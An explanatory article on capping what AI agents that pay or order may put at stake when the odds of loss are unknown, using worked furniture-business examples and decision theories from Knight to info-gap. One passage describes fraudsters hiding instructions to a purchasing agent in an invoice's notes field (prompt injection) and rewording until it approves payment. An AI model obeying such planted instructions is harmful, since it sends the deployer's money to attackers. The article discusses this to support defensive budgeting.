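# Setting risk budgets for AI agents when outcome probabilities are unknown

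## What a risk budget is and why agents' losses are hard to estimate

A risk budget is a limit, set in advance, on how much an AI agent or a group of agents may put at stake in a stated period. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with outside effects, such as paying, ordering, deleting or sending, without a person approving each step. Suppose a furniture maker lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent matches invoices to orders and sends bank transfers. The furniture maker is the agent's deployer, the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its budget. It allows the agent $40,000 a week.

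Exposure is the most the deployer could lose through actions the agent has already taken or has permission to take. On Monday morning the agent has paid nobody, but the exposure is already $40,000, because the agent could send the whole budget to a fraudster and the bank might recover none of it. By Thursday the agent has used $34,000 of the budget, having paid out $25,000 and placed a binding order for $9,000 of timber, payable next month. Then an invoice for $7,500 arrives, which would bring the total to $41,500. With a hard cap the payment system blocks the transfer, while with a soft cap the transfer goes through and somebody at the company gets a warning. Only the hard cap can limit the loss to $40,000, and it does so only if the agent has no way to cost the company money other than paying and ordering.

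None of this required a probability, but two standard measures of risk in finance do. Value-at-risk is the amount that losses exceed only with a stated small probability, such as 1%. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, such as the worst 1%. Suppose the furniture maker knew that out of every 1,000 weeks, 985 pass without a loss, 10 bring a duplicate payment that costs $2,000, and 5 bring a fraud that takes the full $40,000. Losses exceed $2,000 in 0.5% of weeks, so the 1% value-at-risk is $2,000. The worst 1% consists of five weeks with frauds and five with duplicate payments, so the expected shortfall is their average loss, $21,000. Now suppose fraud strikes in 15 weeks out of 1,000 instead of 5.

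| | Fraud in 5 weeks of 1,000 | Fraud in 15 weeks of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly loss | $220 | $620 |
| Value-at-risk (1%) | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected shortfall (worst 1%) | $21,000 | $40,000 |
| Exposure under the hard cap | $40,000 | $40,000 |

Value-at-risk rises twentyfold when one guess rises by one percentage point. The company would also struggle to find out which column describes it. If the weeks are independent, the probability of a full year without a fraud is 77% in the first column and 46% in the second, so a fraud-free first year would do little to show which is right. Exposure is the same in both columns, which is the main attraction of budgeting it when nobody knows the odds. The drawback is that a cap of this kind treats a supplier of twenty years' standing and a complete stranger alike.

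### Known odds and missing odds

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not know the distribution, usually because the situation is so unusual that "it is impossible to form a group of instances". Someone who knows the distribution can pool many instances to make the total nearly predictable, which is how an insurer of ten thousand houses can plan for fires.

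Knight did not treat the line between risk and uncertainty as absolute. He thought that even judgments about unique situations show some regularity when grouped, though within narrow limits. An agent's thousands of small routine payments are therefore closer to risk, while the one fraud that empties the account is closer to uncertainty. He also said that hardly any sensible person treats a single case as completely isolated, unless their whole fortune or their life is at stake. A loss that ends the business is such a case, because there are no later weeks in which better luck could make up for it.

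Policy analysts now often speak of "deep uncertainty", which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines as a situation where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probability distributions for its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. The missing probability distributions are the main problem for setting a risk budget.

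Some analysts doubt that the category is needed. Experts in Uncertainty's *Deep Uncertainty* summarizes this view, which holds that subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes something, is enough if the analyst carefully checks how much the conclusions change when that number changes. The table above is a small check of this kind, and the value-at-risk figure fails it, so even an analyst who fully accepts subjective probability can decline to base a spending limit on a guess about fraud.

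### Why estimates of agents' losses fail

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that insurers can learn to cover agents on a large scale, but they also describe in detail why agents' losses are hard to estimate. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which presumably gains if they are right, so the obstacles they concede deserve some weight.

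Insurers normally estimate losses from past claims, but there are few claims involving agents. Trout and colleagues describe incident data as scarce, though growing quickly, and as far as they know, public incident databases rarely if ever give the cost of an incident in dollars. Many disputes end in private settlements, and lawsuits can take years. Some failures are never recorded because a faulty agent often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong output. At the furniture maker, this could be a year of slightly inflated invoices that nobody queried. The shortage of data affects estimates of how often losses occur more than estimates of their size. A data breach or bad financial advice creates much the same liability whether an employee or an agent is responsible, so a deployer can use older figures to estimate severity, but there are no older figures for how often agents will cause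 these losses.

Even a good claims record would soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete without human intervention doubles about every four months. At that pace, tasks would become about 500 times longer over three years of claims. If the earliest claims involved five-minute tasks, the latest would involve tasks that fill a working week. Deployers also change what they use agents for, and their usage tends to jump when they move from a pilot to full production.

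Longer tasks do not necessarily mean more losses per task. Between 2023 and 2025, Trout and colleagues' index of AI incidents grew by roughly 100% a year while their index of usage grew by roughly 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions. But if the figures are even roughly right, the rate fell by a factor of five in two years, which is encouraging for deployers but makes it hard to extrapolate from last year's rate.

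The average loss can also rise as incidents become rarer, if those that still occur are severe enough. In the first column of the table, five frauds in 1,000 weeks account for $200 of the $220 average. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are growing. In 2022 the well-known case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search feature, with contracts worth tens of millions of dollars at issue. They say that unless somebody works to control the worst cases, losses from agents could become heavy-tailed, meaning that rare and severe events make up most of the expected loss. A few lawsuits do not prove a heavy tail, but a deployer with a short record cannot rule one out, because a short record can easily miss the rare losses that would reveal it.

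Pooling the records of many deployers makes loss rates easier to estimate only if the losses are independent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, who elsewhere describe the same figure as a share of the enterprise market for models accessed through an API. Suppose 200 companies run similar purchasing agents and each suffers a fraud in 0.5% of weeks. If the frauds are independent, the group sees about one a week and can estimate the rate within months. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, the group averages 199 weeks without fraud for every week in which all 200 companies are hit, so the pooled record holds no more information about the rate than one company's record.

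Agents do sometimes share flaws. For example, researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customer data. The risk is smaller because providers run several model families that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup from a second provider, and engineers patch flaws fast. Trout and colleagues know of no attack on a weakness common to all agents that has gone beyond a demonstration and caused a major loss. Backups help most against outages, though, because an outage is obvious. If an agent pays the wrong people without any visible failure, the developer won't switch providers until someone notices.

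Fraud losses are harder to estimate than accidental ones because an adversary chooses the cases the agent sees. Suppose the furniture maker tests its agent on ordinary invoices and finds that it wrongly approves one in 10,000. A fraudster will try different wordings, perhaps hiding instructions to the agent in the notes field (a technique called prompt injection), and once a wording works he will send it again. The agent's error rate on his invoices may be close to 100%. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, much as they have struggled with cybercrime. They recommend red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system, mainly to find out how bad a failure can get. Red teaming does not measure how often future attacks will occur.

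However, Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s insurers were rating nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy despite having very little data. They attribute this partly to on-site inspections and dedicated engineering staff, and they hope that performance tests can similarly make up for missing claims data on agents. They estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning from service takes about fifty years for nuclear plants and about eight months for agents. They see the shorter cycle as a hopeful sign because lessons come back sooner, but it also limits the comparison because an inspector's findings about an agent go out of date sooner.

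### The case for estimating anyway

One way to handle stale estimates is to keep updating them. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitoring system that would do this for as long as an AI system operates, and they base a risk budget on its output. They define risk as expected harm, R = Σ L(ω) p(ω), where L(ω) is the harm from each possible outcome ω and p(ω) is the outcome's probability. The budget is the largest R the deployer will accept. It limits expected harm rather than exposure, although both limits are called risk budgets. A budget of $500 a week in expected harm would permit the purchasing agent in the first column of the table, at $220, and forbid it in the second, at $620, even though the agent could lose $40,000 in either case.

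Banerjee and Raju divide the risk among the system's data, hardware and model, and give each component its own budget. Nobody can observe these risks directly, so a monitor infers them. It predicts the system's next interaction, measures how improbable the actual one was, and works out which component has probably become riskier. It then adjusts its own model and, if a component's rating passes its threshold, the system's configuration. In their worked example, which uses invented numbers, a medical assistant that usually answers cautiously gives a confident, unsourced reply about combining two drugs. The monitor had put the probability of such a reply at 4%. It now rates the data component at 0.977, above the threshold of 0.3, so it cuts off a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may answer with high confidence.

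This design answers part of the objection about ageing records. Its training examples can come from controlled experiments, red-team exercises and audits, so there is no need to wait for insurance claims. Banerjee and Raju also prove that every component stays within its budget throughout a given number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of a breach that the deployer will tolerate over those steps. The proof assumes that the monitor's estimated breach probabilities understate the true ones by no more than a known error. It also assumes that the available interventions can keep the estimates so low that, with the error added to each, they sum to at most δ across all components and steps.

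The proof adds up small probabilities, but its conditions are hard to meet. With δ at 5%, three components and 30 steps, an equal split allows each component about a 1 in 1,800 chance of a breach at each step. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence by counting alone, a deployer would need about 5,400 independent observations without a breach, from a system that stayed the same throughout. Because the component risks are hidden, the deployer would also need audits good enough to recognise a breach. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that each deployment needs its own calibration, that good starting estimates for complex systems remain an open problem, and that they have not yet validated the framework experimentally on large systems or benchmark datasets.

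Some of an agent's losses could plausibly meet the conditions. Duplicate payments are a good example because the agent handles thousands of similar invoices, the month-end accounts reveal most errors, and no single error costs more than one invoice. Large frauds meet almost none of the conditions. The monitor also changes what the system can do only after observing an action, so a single irrecoverable payment of $40,000 is gone before the monitor responds, unless an earlier adjustment already required human approval for large transfers. Continually updated estimates therefore look useful inside a hard cap, for instance to decide which payments a person should check, but they are a poor replacement for the cap until the deployer has tested their calibration on the losses that matter most.

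### The order of decisions

A deployer without reliable odds still has to settle the following, in roughly this order, because each answer constrains the next.

1. How much can it lose in total and still operate? This is its loss capacity, and it sets the ceiling.
2. How far below the ceiling should the cap sit? Formal rules exist for choosing without probabilities.
3. What does the budget count: payments alone, or also orders, deleted data and messages that create legal liability?
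4. How much should each action take off the remaining budget? The simplest charge is face value, the full amount the action commits before any hoped-for refund.
5. How do charges add up across agents that may fail together, and how long is the window, the period after which the budget refills?
6. What enforces the cap, and where does the deployer keep the ledger, the running record of charges, so that the agent cannot alter it?
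7. Which of the losses that a cap does not stop should it insure, and up to what policy limit, the most the insurer will pay?
8. What evidence would justify raising the budget, and what should cut it?

The furniture maker picked its $40,000 without asking whether it could stand to lose that sum, and then lose it again the week after.

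## Setting the ceiling from what the owner can afford to lose

If fraud occurs in 5 weeks out of 1,000, the agent loses the furniture maker an average of $220 a week. If it also saves $1,000 a week in clerical work, the company gains $780 a week on average, or about $200,000 over five years, and can recover from a $40,000 fraud. A smaller workshop might run the same agent with the same odds, but spend the savings as they arrive and have to close if it lost $40,000. It would have only a 27% chance of getting through five years without a fraud, and the agent would save it nothing after it closed, so the $780 average would be little use to its owner.

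If the company repeats a bet with good odds, an overall loss becomes less likely, but the largest possible loss grows. For 260 weeks at $40,000, it is $10.4 million. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson attacked the reasoning that good odds win out if a bet is repeated often enough. Clark, in *Allais paradox*, reports a similar view from the economist Maurice Allais, who thought that prudent people begin by fixing a maximum loss that they will not exceed in any circumstances.

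For a risk budget, that maximum is the deployer's loss capacity, and staying in operation can mean more than avoiding bankruptcy. *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) sets the survival level at the point where an investor has to change their usual consumption or operations drastically. A furniture maker that had to lay off half its joiners would have fallen below that level even if it stayed solvent. Loss capacity is roughly the cash a company can get, minus what it must pay out before new revenue arrives. That cash should not include a credit line that the bank might withdraw if it heard of a fraud. Suppose the furniture maker estimates its loss capacity at $200,000.

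### From loss capacity to a cap

A cap limits the loss in one window, but a faulty agent can use up several windows before anyone stops it, and it can fail again after the company has repaired and restarted it. The working formula is:

worst total loss = cap per window × windows that pass before someone halts the agent × episodes before the deployer withdraws it

If the furniture maker needs five days to notice a problem and would withdraw the agent after a second episode, a capacity of $200,000 allows a budget of $200,000 / (5 × 2) = $20,000 a day. The five days must include both the day the problem starts and the day somebody acts, because the agent can spend a full budget on each. The original budget of $40,000 a week also stays within the capacity, but only by luck. An episode of five working days that begins midweek can use two weekly budgets, so two episodes could cost up to $160,000.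 If the company took ten working days to notice, each episode could use three weekly budgets, and the total could reach $240,000, which exceeds the capacity.

The formula does not use a probability of fraud, and the company has some control over every term. If it reconciled its bank account daily and halted the agent the same day, the ceiling would rise to $100,000 a day. If it withdrew the agent after one episode instead of two, the ceiling would double.

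The detection time is the weak point. If nobody queries the slightly inflated invoices for a year, they could draw on about 250 daily budgets, a theoretical exposure of $5 million at $20,000 a day. The company can test its estimate by planting a false invoice and counting the days until someone objects. It can also make the agent's permission to pay expire every five days unless a person has checked the accounts. Neither measure helps much against a fraud that a careful check would miss, so the five-day estimate remains a judgment, but the company can test it far more easily than the odds of a fraud.

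### Fixed amounts, fixed fractions and the Kelly rule

The $20,000 cap is a tenth of the company's capacity. The company could instead set the cap at a tenth of whatever capacity remains. Ten full losses at the fixed cap would use up the whole $200,000, but ten at the shrinking cap would leave 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, which is about $70,000. The cap would then be about $7,000 a day, too low for the agent to pay a $7,500 invoice. Some owners would welcome that restriction, while others would find it a nuisance.

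A fractional cap protects the company only if someone records each loss before the next window opens. During five days of undetected fraud, nobody updates the remaining capacity, so the company loses $100,000 under either rule. In a second episode, the fractional cap starts at $10,000 and the company loses $50,000, compared with another $100,000 under the fixed cap. A fractional cap also rises after a profitable year, even though nobody has learned anything new about the agent. Using the lower of the two caps prevents this.

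Gamblers and some investors choose the fraction by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Take a stake that earns a profit of b per dollar with probability 1 − p and vanishes with probability p. The Kelly fraction is

f = (1 − p) − p/b

Suppose each dollar within the agent's reach earns the company one cent a week in saved labour and early-payment discounts, so b = 0.01. If fraud occurs in 5 weeks out of 1,000, the rule gives a stake of 49.5% of reserves. If the fraud rate is one percentage point higher, at 15 weeks out of 1,000, the fraction is negative and the company should stake nothing.

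The argument for the rule in *On expected utility, part 1* assumes an extremely large number of similar bets at given odds. *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy* (Geman, Geman and Taleb, 2014) adds that Kelly's original method requires a firm worst case and fairly precise knowledge of future returns, such as their average. A hard cap sets the worst case, but the furniture maker's records are not enough to estimate the average, which depends mostly on the rare frauds.

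### The theory behind a hard bound

A. D. Roy made survival central to investment theory in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (Econometrica, 1952). In Chiu, Wong and Li's version, from *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (2012), the investor sets a disaster level and, among portfolios whose average outcome is at least that high, picks the one with the smallest probability of disaster.

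An investor who does not know the full distribution can still bound that probability with Chebyshev's inequality. If final wealth has mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability that it ends at or below a disaster level d is at most σ²/(m − d)². But the investor needs good estimates of m and σ. Suppose the furniture maker's records contain only duplicate payments, a $2,000 loss in 1% of weeks. The mean weekly loss is then $20 and the standard deviation $199, and the inequality implies that a $40,000 loss happens in at most one week in 40,000. If fraud in fact causes such a loss one week in 200, the error lies in the estimated mean and standard deviation, because the records were too short to include a fraud.

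Arzac objects to a close relative of Roy's rule that maximizes average wealth while keeping the probability of ruin within a fixed limit α. Under this rule, no gain, however large, can justify raising α slightly, which conflicts with the standard axioms of rational choice. No particular α is right in advance, either. In his numerical example, the rule selects a portfolio with an average wealth of 0.97 when the limit is 55%. A coin toss between two other portfolios, with ruin probabilities of 35% and 75%, has the same 55% chance of ruin but a higher average wealth of 1.005.

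Arzac instead values wealth at its face amount and subtracts a fixed penalty whenever it falls below the survival level. A stake too small to cause ruin then incurs no penalty, so the investor can judge it on its average gain alone. The same is true of a deployer whose total exposure stays under its loss capacity. The objection still partly applies to the ceiling itself, which amounts to setting α at zero. A start-up with three months of cash left might reasonably accept a small chance of ruin for a large gain. But it would need to know that the chance was small, and it usually doesn't know this about an agent's worst failures.

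The safety-first rule can also encourage gambling after a loss. Chiu and colleagues found that it can produce highly leveraged strategies if the investor trades continuously and drops the condition on the average outcome. Someone who is already below a threshold, and cares only about the probability of ending below it, has no reason to limit further losses. A ceiling stated in dollars does not create this incentive.

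Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) gives a reason to distrust estimates of extreme losses even when the record is long. Suppose an analyst knows that shocks to consumption growth follow a bell curve but has to estimate its spread from a finite number of observations. The true spread may be larger than the sample suggests, and averaging over all the possible spreads gives a distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size. For a risk-averse society, the value of one more unit of consumption grows exponentially with the size of the disaster. That value rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of the extra unit is infinite, however many observations the analyst has.

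Weitzman gets a finite answer by assuming a floor below which consumption cannot fall. His "dismal theorem" is that the answer grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. The floor depends on how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction, and under his illustrative assumptions it is 1% or 0.1% of current consumption. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but the choice between them can change the result of a cost-benefit analysis. The only legitimate way he sees to avoid this problem is to have "strong a priori knowledge that restrains the extent of total damages".

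A hard cap can provide that knowledge for the losses it covers, because a payment system that refuses transfers above the cap prevents those losses. An analyst who cuts off the tail of a distribution in a spreadsheet is only assuming that larger losses will not happen.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of distribution matters but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which leave out a wide range of uncertain situations. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. The theorem probably doesn't cover a single company, since its owners can lose only what they have. But the more modest point still applies, that a finite record cannot settle how bad the tail is.

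Geman and colleagues start from the limits that financial firms impose on their traders. In their simplest case, an investor keeps 80% of a portfolio in cash, so the risk of losing more than 20% is zero under every possible model of returns, provided the investor does not count changes in the value of cash as risk. A company with $1 million in cash gets the same protection if its agent can access only $200,000 and cannot borrow against the rest.

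They then derive a more general result, in which the investor specifies a value-at-risk, an expected shortfall and a further condition such as the average return. They assume as little as possible beyond these constraints by choosing the distribution with maximum entropy, meaning the one whose outcome is least predictable. This produces what they call a barbell, a portfolio that combines extreme caution in one part with high risk in the other.

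The furniture maker knows neither the value-at-risk nor the expected shortfall, which the general result takes as given. It can still use the cautious half of the barbell, which gives it a good reason to put most of its money out of the agent's reach. The speculative half suits investments that might return many times their cost, because the loss is bounded and the gain could be very large. A purchasing agent has nearly the opposite profile, with small, steady savings and a rare large loss, so the barbell gives the company little reason to let the agent take wild risks with the remaining money.

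### When the loss falls on someone else

Loss capacity measures only what the deployer can lose. Suppose the furniture maker's agent emails several hundred customers' bank details to a fraudster, who steals $1 million from them. If a court holds the company liable, the company pays what it can and closes, and the customers bear the rest. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) argues that a party with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, so it takes too little care and takes up dangerous activities too readily.

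In Shavell's model, a party spends x on care, which reduces the probability p(x) of causing harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. A party with assets y instead minimises x + p(x) · min(y, h), because it cannot pay more than it has. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives an example that fits an agent well if its numbers are read in thousands of dollars. An accident would do $100,000 of harm, and a precaution costing $2,490 cuts its probability from 15% to 10%. For an agent, the precaution might be a clerk who reads its outgoing messages. It prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth having. A company with $50,000 in assets expects to save $2,500 of its own money, which is just enough to justify buying the precaution, but a company with $20,000 expects to save only $1,000 and so does not buy it.

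These figures assume strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless, and Shavell shows that this strengthens the incentive to take care. The company with $20,000 would now spend $2,490 on the precaution, because doing so removes a 15% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $3,000. A company with less than $16,600 would still skip the precaution. The rule also requires courts to know what counts as due care for a purchasing agent.

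Shavell considers several remedies, and all of them have drawbacks. A minimum asset requirement keeps out the companies with the weakest incentives, but it also keeps out some that ought to operate. He imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who would willingly pay the $100,000. For this reason, the best requirement in his later model is always lower than the possible harm. Owners can also sometimes shield assets from liability. Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for more of the expected harm through its premium, but the company takes less care if the insurer cannot observe its precautions.

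Lawmakers can also extend liability to another party, such as a parent company or a lender. This reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the company does. The developer of the agent's underlying model would often have the assets, but it may see little of how a furniture maker has set up its payments. Direct safety regulation works even on a company with no assets, if the regulator knows which precautions to require. But it doesn't discourage a company that follows the rules from using an agent where the harm outweighs the benefit. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, but they are costly to impose.

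A deployer can also correct the problem in its own budget by counting possible harm to others in full, even if it exceeds what the deployer could pay. Under a $200,000 ceiling, the agent would then need a person's approval to send an email that could cost customers $1 million, however unlikely the harm seems. This rule places the tightest restrictions on agents at the companies with the fewest assets, which take the least care in Shavell's model. Those companies also have the least financial reason to adopt the rule voluntarily, and it covers only harms that somebody has identified and estimated.

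## Choosing a cap below the ceiling without probabilities

A deployer's ceiling shows how much it could survive losing, but risking that much may not be worthwhile. Suppose a furniture chain, a much larger business than the furniture maker, wants an agent to buy its inventory. Its loss capacity allows a cap of up to $250,000 a month. The managers are considering four caps and can imagine three ways the agent might turn out. They can estimate the chain's monthly gain or loss for each cap under each outcome, but not how likely each outcome is.

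| Monthly cap ($ thousands) | Agent is reliable | Agent errs sometimes | Agent fails completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | −10 |
| 50 | 9 | 3 | −50 |
| 250 | 20 | −10 | −250 |

A reliable agent earns more with a larger cap, though each extra dollar earns less because the agent takes the best bargains first. An agent that sometimes errs still makes money on small budgets, but with $250,000 its mistakes cost more than it saves. An agent that fails completely loses the whole cap.

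According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that a person should discard any option if another does at least as well in every case and better in at least one, and the hard part is choosing among the options that remain. This rule eliminates none of the four options here. The $10,000 cap is not the best in any column, but it beats zero in two columns and the larger caps in the third.

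### Maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. The worst outcomes for the four caps are 0, −10, −50 and −250, so under this rule the chain should set the cap at zero, and the agent buys nothing.

The same thing happens with any agent that could conceivably lose money, however much it might earn. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for human managers. In the paper, a company's headquarters must decide how much a manager may invest in a project that could prove worthless. Maximising the worst-case profit would mean never investing, so the paper uses a different rule.

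The answer also depends heavily on which cases the managers list. If they left out complete failure as too far-fetched, the worst outcomes would be 0, 2, 3 and −10, and the maximin cap would rise from zero to $50,000. Deciding what is too far-fetched to list is a judgment about probability, which is what they were trying to avoid.

Maximin is easier to defend when somebody is trying to bring about the worst case, as an opponent does in the game theory that inspired Wald, or as a fraudster does by rewording invoices until one gets through. But the chain has already ruled out any cap that could ruin it, which removes much of the reason for refusing every gamble. Maximin makes most sense when the chain loses little by refusing, for instance when the agent would only be doing a yearly job that a clerk could do in an hour.

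### Minimax regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested looking at missed opportunities as well as losses. The regret of a cap in a given case is the best payoff that any available cap would have earned in that case, minus what this cap earns. The minimax regret rule is to choose the cap whose largest regret is smallest. If w(c, s) is the payoff of cap c in case s, the rule minimises

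max over s of [ max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ]

where d runs over all the available caps.

| Monthly cap ($ thousands) | Regret if reliable | Regret if it errs sometimes | Regret if it fails | Largest regret | Largest regret without the 250 option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 9 |
| 10 | 16 | 1 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| 50 | 11 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 250 | 0 | 13 | 250 | 250 | – |

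The chain should now choose a cap of $10,000. With a cap of zero it might miss a gain of $20,000, while with $10,000 the most it can miss is $16,000. Minimax regret and maximin give the same answer only in special cases, such as when the best available payoff is the same in every column.

The last column of the table shows the standard objection. Suppose the bank withdraws a credit line and the chain's ceiling falls to $100,000. The managers delete the $250,000 option, which they were not going to choose. The most they could have earned from a reliable agent is now $9,000 instead of $20,000, so the largest regret of a zero cap falls to $9,000. The largest regret of the $10,000 cap is $10,000, so the rule now picks zero instead of $10,000. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the choice between two options should not depend on a third that nobody takes.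 A manager who wanted the chain to use the agent could exploit this by adding a very high cap to the list.

A defender of the rule can reply that the $20,000 was a real opportunity only while the chain could afford the larger cap, and that anyone who cares about missed opportunities has reason to care which ones were open. This reply is fair if the ceiling determines which caps are on the list, but weak if the person preparing the list chooses them. The managers should therefore settle the list before anyone calculates regret.

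Hu and colleagues avoid a hand-picked list by letting the cap take any value up to the available capital, K. In their model the manager knows more about the project than headquarters does, but may overspend because she enjoys running something large. Headquarters knows only the highest possible profit per dollar, α, and the largest loss per dollar that her overspending could cause, β. A cap of k could forgo a profit of α(K − k) if the project is excellent, or lose βk if it is bad. Raising the cap reduces one regret and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

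k = α / (α + β) × K

Hu and colleagues prove that, if headquarters cannot pay the manager for restraint, no more complicated set of permitted amounts has a smaller worst-case regret than this cap. To apply the formula to a purchasing agent, suppose each dollar could earn at most 8 cents a month and a failure could take the whole dollar. With α = 0.08, β = 1 and K = $250,000, the cap is about $18,500.

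The formula is easy to use because it needs two bounds and no probabilities, but the cap depends heavily on the bound on profit. In the chain's table, the first $10,000 can earn 40 cents on the dollar, and setting α at 0.4 would raise the cap to about $71,000. The formula also has a version of the problem with deleted options, because halving K halves the cap even though the agent is no more dangerous.

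### Hurwicz's rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between assuming the worst and hoping for the best. The managers choose a weight w between 0 and 1 for the worst outcome, give the best outcome the remaining 1 − w, and pick the cap with the highest score. In thousands of dollars, the scores are:

- cap of 0: 0
- cap of 10: 4(1 − w) − 10w = 4 − 14w
- cap of 50: 9(1 − w) − 50w = 9 − 59w
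- cap of 250: 20(1 − w) − 250w = 20 − 270w

At w = 1 this is maximin, and the cap is zero. The best cap rises to $10,000 when w falls below 0.29, $50,000 below 0.11 and $250,000 below 0.05.

The weight expresses caution, and no evidence could show that a manager has chosen the wrong one. The rule also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. The largest cap would keep the same score if an agent that errs sometimes lost $200,000 under it instead of $10,000. Hurwicz's rule is therefore a weak basis for setting a budget, though it can help managers understand a disagreement. Anyone who argues for $250,000 is giving the worst case less than a twentieth of the weight, and may not want to defend that to the board.

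### Maxmin expected utility

Managers who can't estimate the probability of complete failure may still be confident that it lies below some bound. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory of choice, maxmin expected utility, that can use this partial knowledge. The decision-maker considers a set of probability distributions, calculates each option's expected payoff under every distribution, and chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. Strictly, the payoffs are utilities, but we can use dollars here because the chain can survive any loss in the table.

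Let p be the probability of complete failure, and assume the other two cases are equally likely. The expected payoffs are then 3 − 13p for the $10,000 cap, 6 − 56p for $50,000 and 5 − 255p for $250,000. All three fall as p rises, so if the managers know only that p is at most b, each cap's expected payoff is lowest at p = b.

The $50,000 cap beats the $10,000 cap if 6 − 56b is greater than 3 − 13b, so b must be below 3/43, or about 7%. The $10,000 cap beats a cap of zero if b is below 3/13, or about 23%. If b is above 23%, the chain should not let the agent buy anything. The $250,000 cap is never the best, because even with no chance of complete failure it earns $5,000 on average, against $6,000 for the $50,000 cap.

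The even split is an assumption too. If the managers drop it, the worst distribution for every cap assigns the whole remainder to the agent that errs sometimes. The thresholds then fall from 7% to 2.4% and from 23% to 17%. With a bound between 7% and 17%, $10,000 is the best cap with or without the even split.

The bound needs supporting evidence. If months are independent and the agent never changes, 12 months without a complete failure would support a bound of 23% on the monthly probability of one, with 95% confidence. A bound of 7% would take 42 months, and the chain will probably have replaced the agent by then.

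A person who follows this rule may also ignore good results. One experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) had AI agents choose between two options with random rewards, in an adversarial setting that made it impossible to learn the odds. An agent that maximised the worst case over the permitted odds would stay with its choice even if the other option repeatedly gave higher rewards. According to the paper, this is correct because past rewards in such a setting are no guide to future ones. For the chain, a good month therefore justifies raising the cap only if it also justifies lowering the bound.

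### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before a decision gives an unacceptable result. The robustness of a decision d is

h*(d) = max { h ≥ 0 : r(d, u) ≥ r_c for every u in U(h, ũ) }

Here ũ is the estimate of an unknown quantity u, and U(h, ũ) is the set of values within a distance h of ũ. The performance of decision d is r(d, u), and r_c is the lowest performance the deployer will accept. The deployer chooses the decision with the greatest robustness.

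Suppose the managers estimate the probability of complete failure at 2%, split the remaining 98% evenly among the other outcomes, and want the agent to earn at least $1,000 a month on average to cover its subscription. The $10,000 cap meets this requirement as long as the true probability of complete failure is no more than 15.4%, so the estimate can be 13.4 percentage points too low. With the $50,000 cap, the estimate can be only 6.9 points too low. The $250,000 cap fails the requirement even if the estimate is right, and a cap of zero earns nothing. The managers should therefore choose the $10,000 cap, which meets the requirement over the widest range of error.

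If they demanded $2,500 a month, the $10,000 cap would allow an error of about 2 points and the $50,000 cap about 4, so they should choose the larger cap. A manager with an ambitious target can therefore justify a bigger budget without learning anything new about the agent.

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap theory for years. In *Review 2-2022* (2022), he objects that it examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate. Under deep uncertainty the estimate may be little better than a guess, and there is no reason to expect the truth to lie near it. A decision that is very robust close to the estimate can be very fragile further away. In an earlier article, *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, he argues that the robustness formula is a simple case of Wald's maximin. Ben-Haim distinguishes the two by arguing that info-gap analysis does not require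 knowing the worst case.

In the example with one unknown, searching only near the estimate does no harm. Changing the estimate from 2% to 5% lowers the robustness of both caps by three percentage points, so their ranking stays the same. With a target of $1,000, the smaller cap meets the requirement at every failure probability at which the larger one does, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever anyone believes about that probability. This fits Ben-Haim's (2012) argument that robust decisions made without probabilities are sometimes good probabilistic bets.

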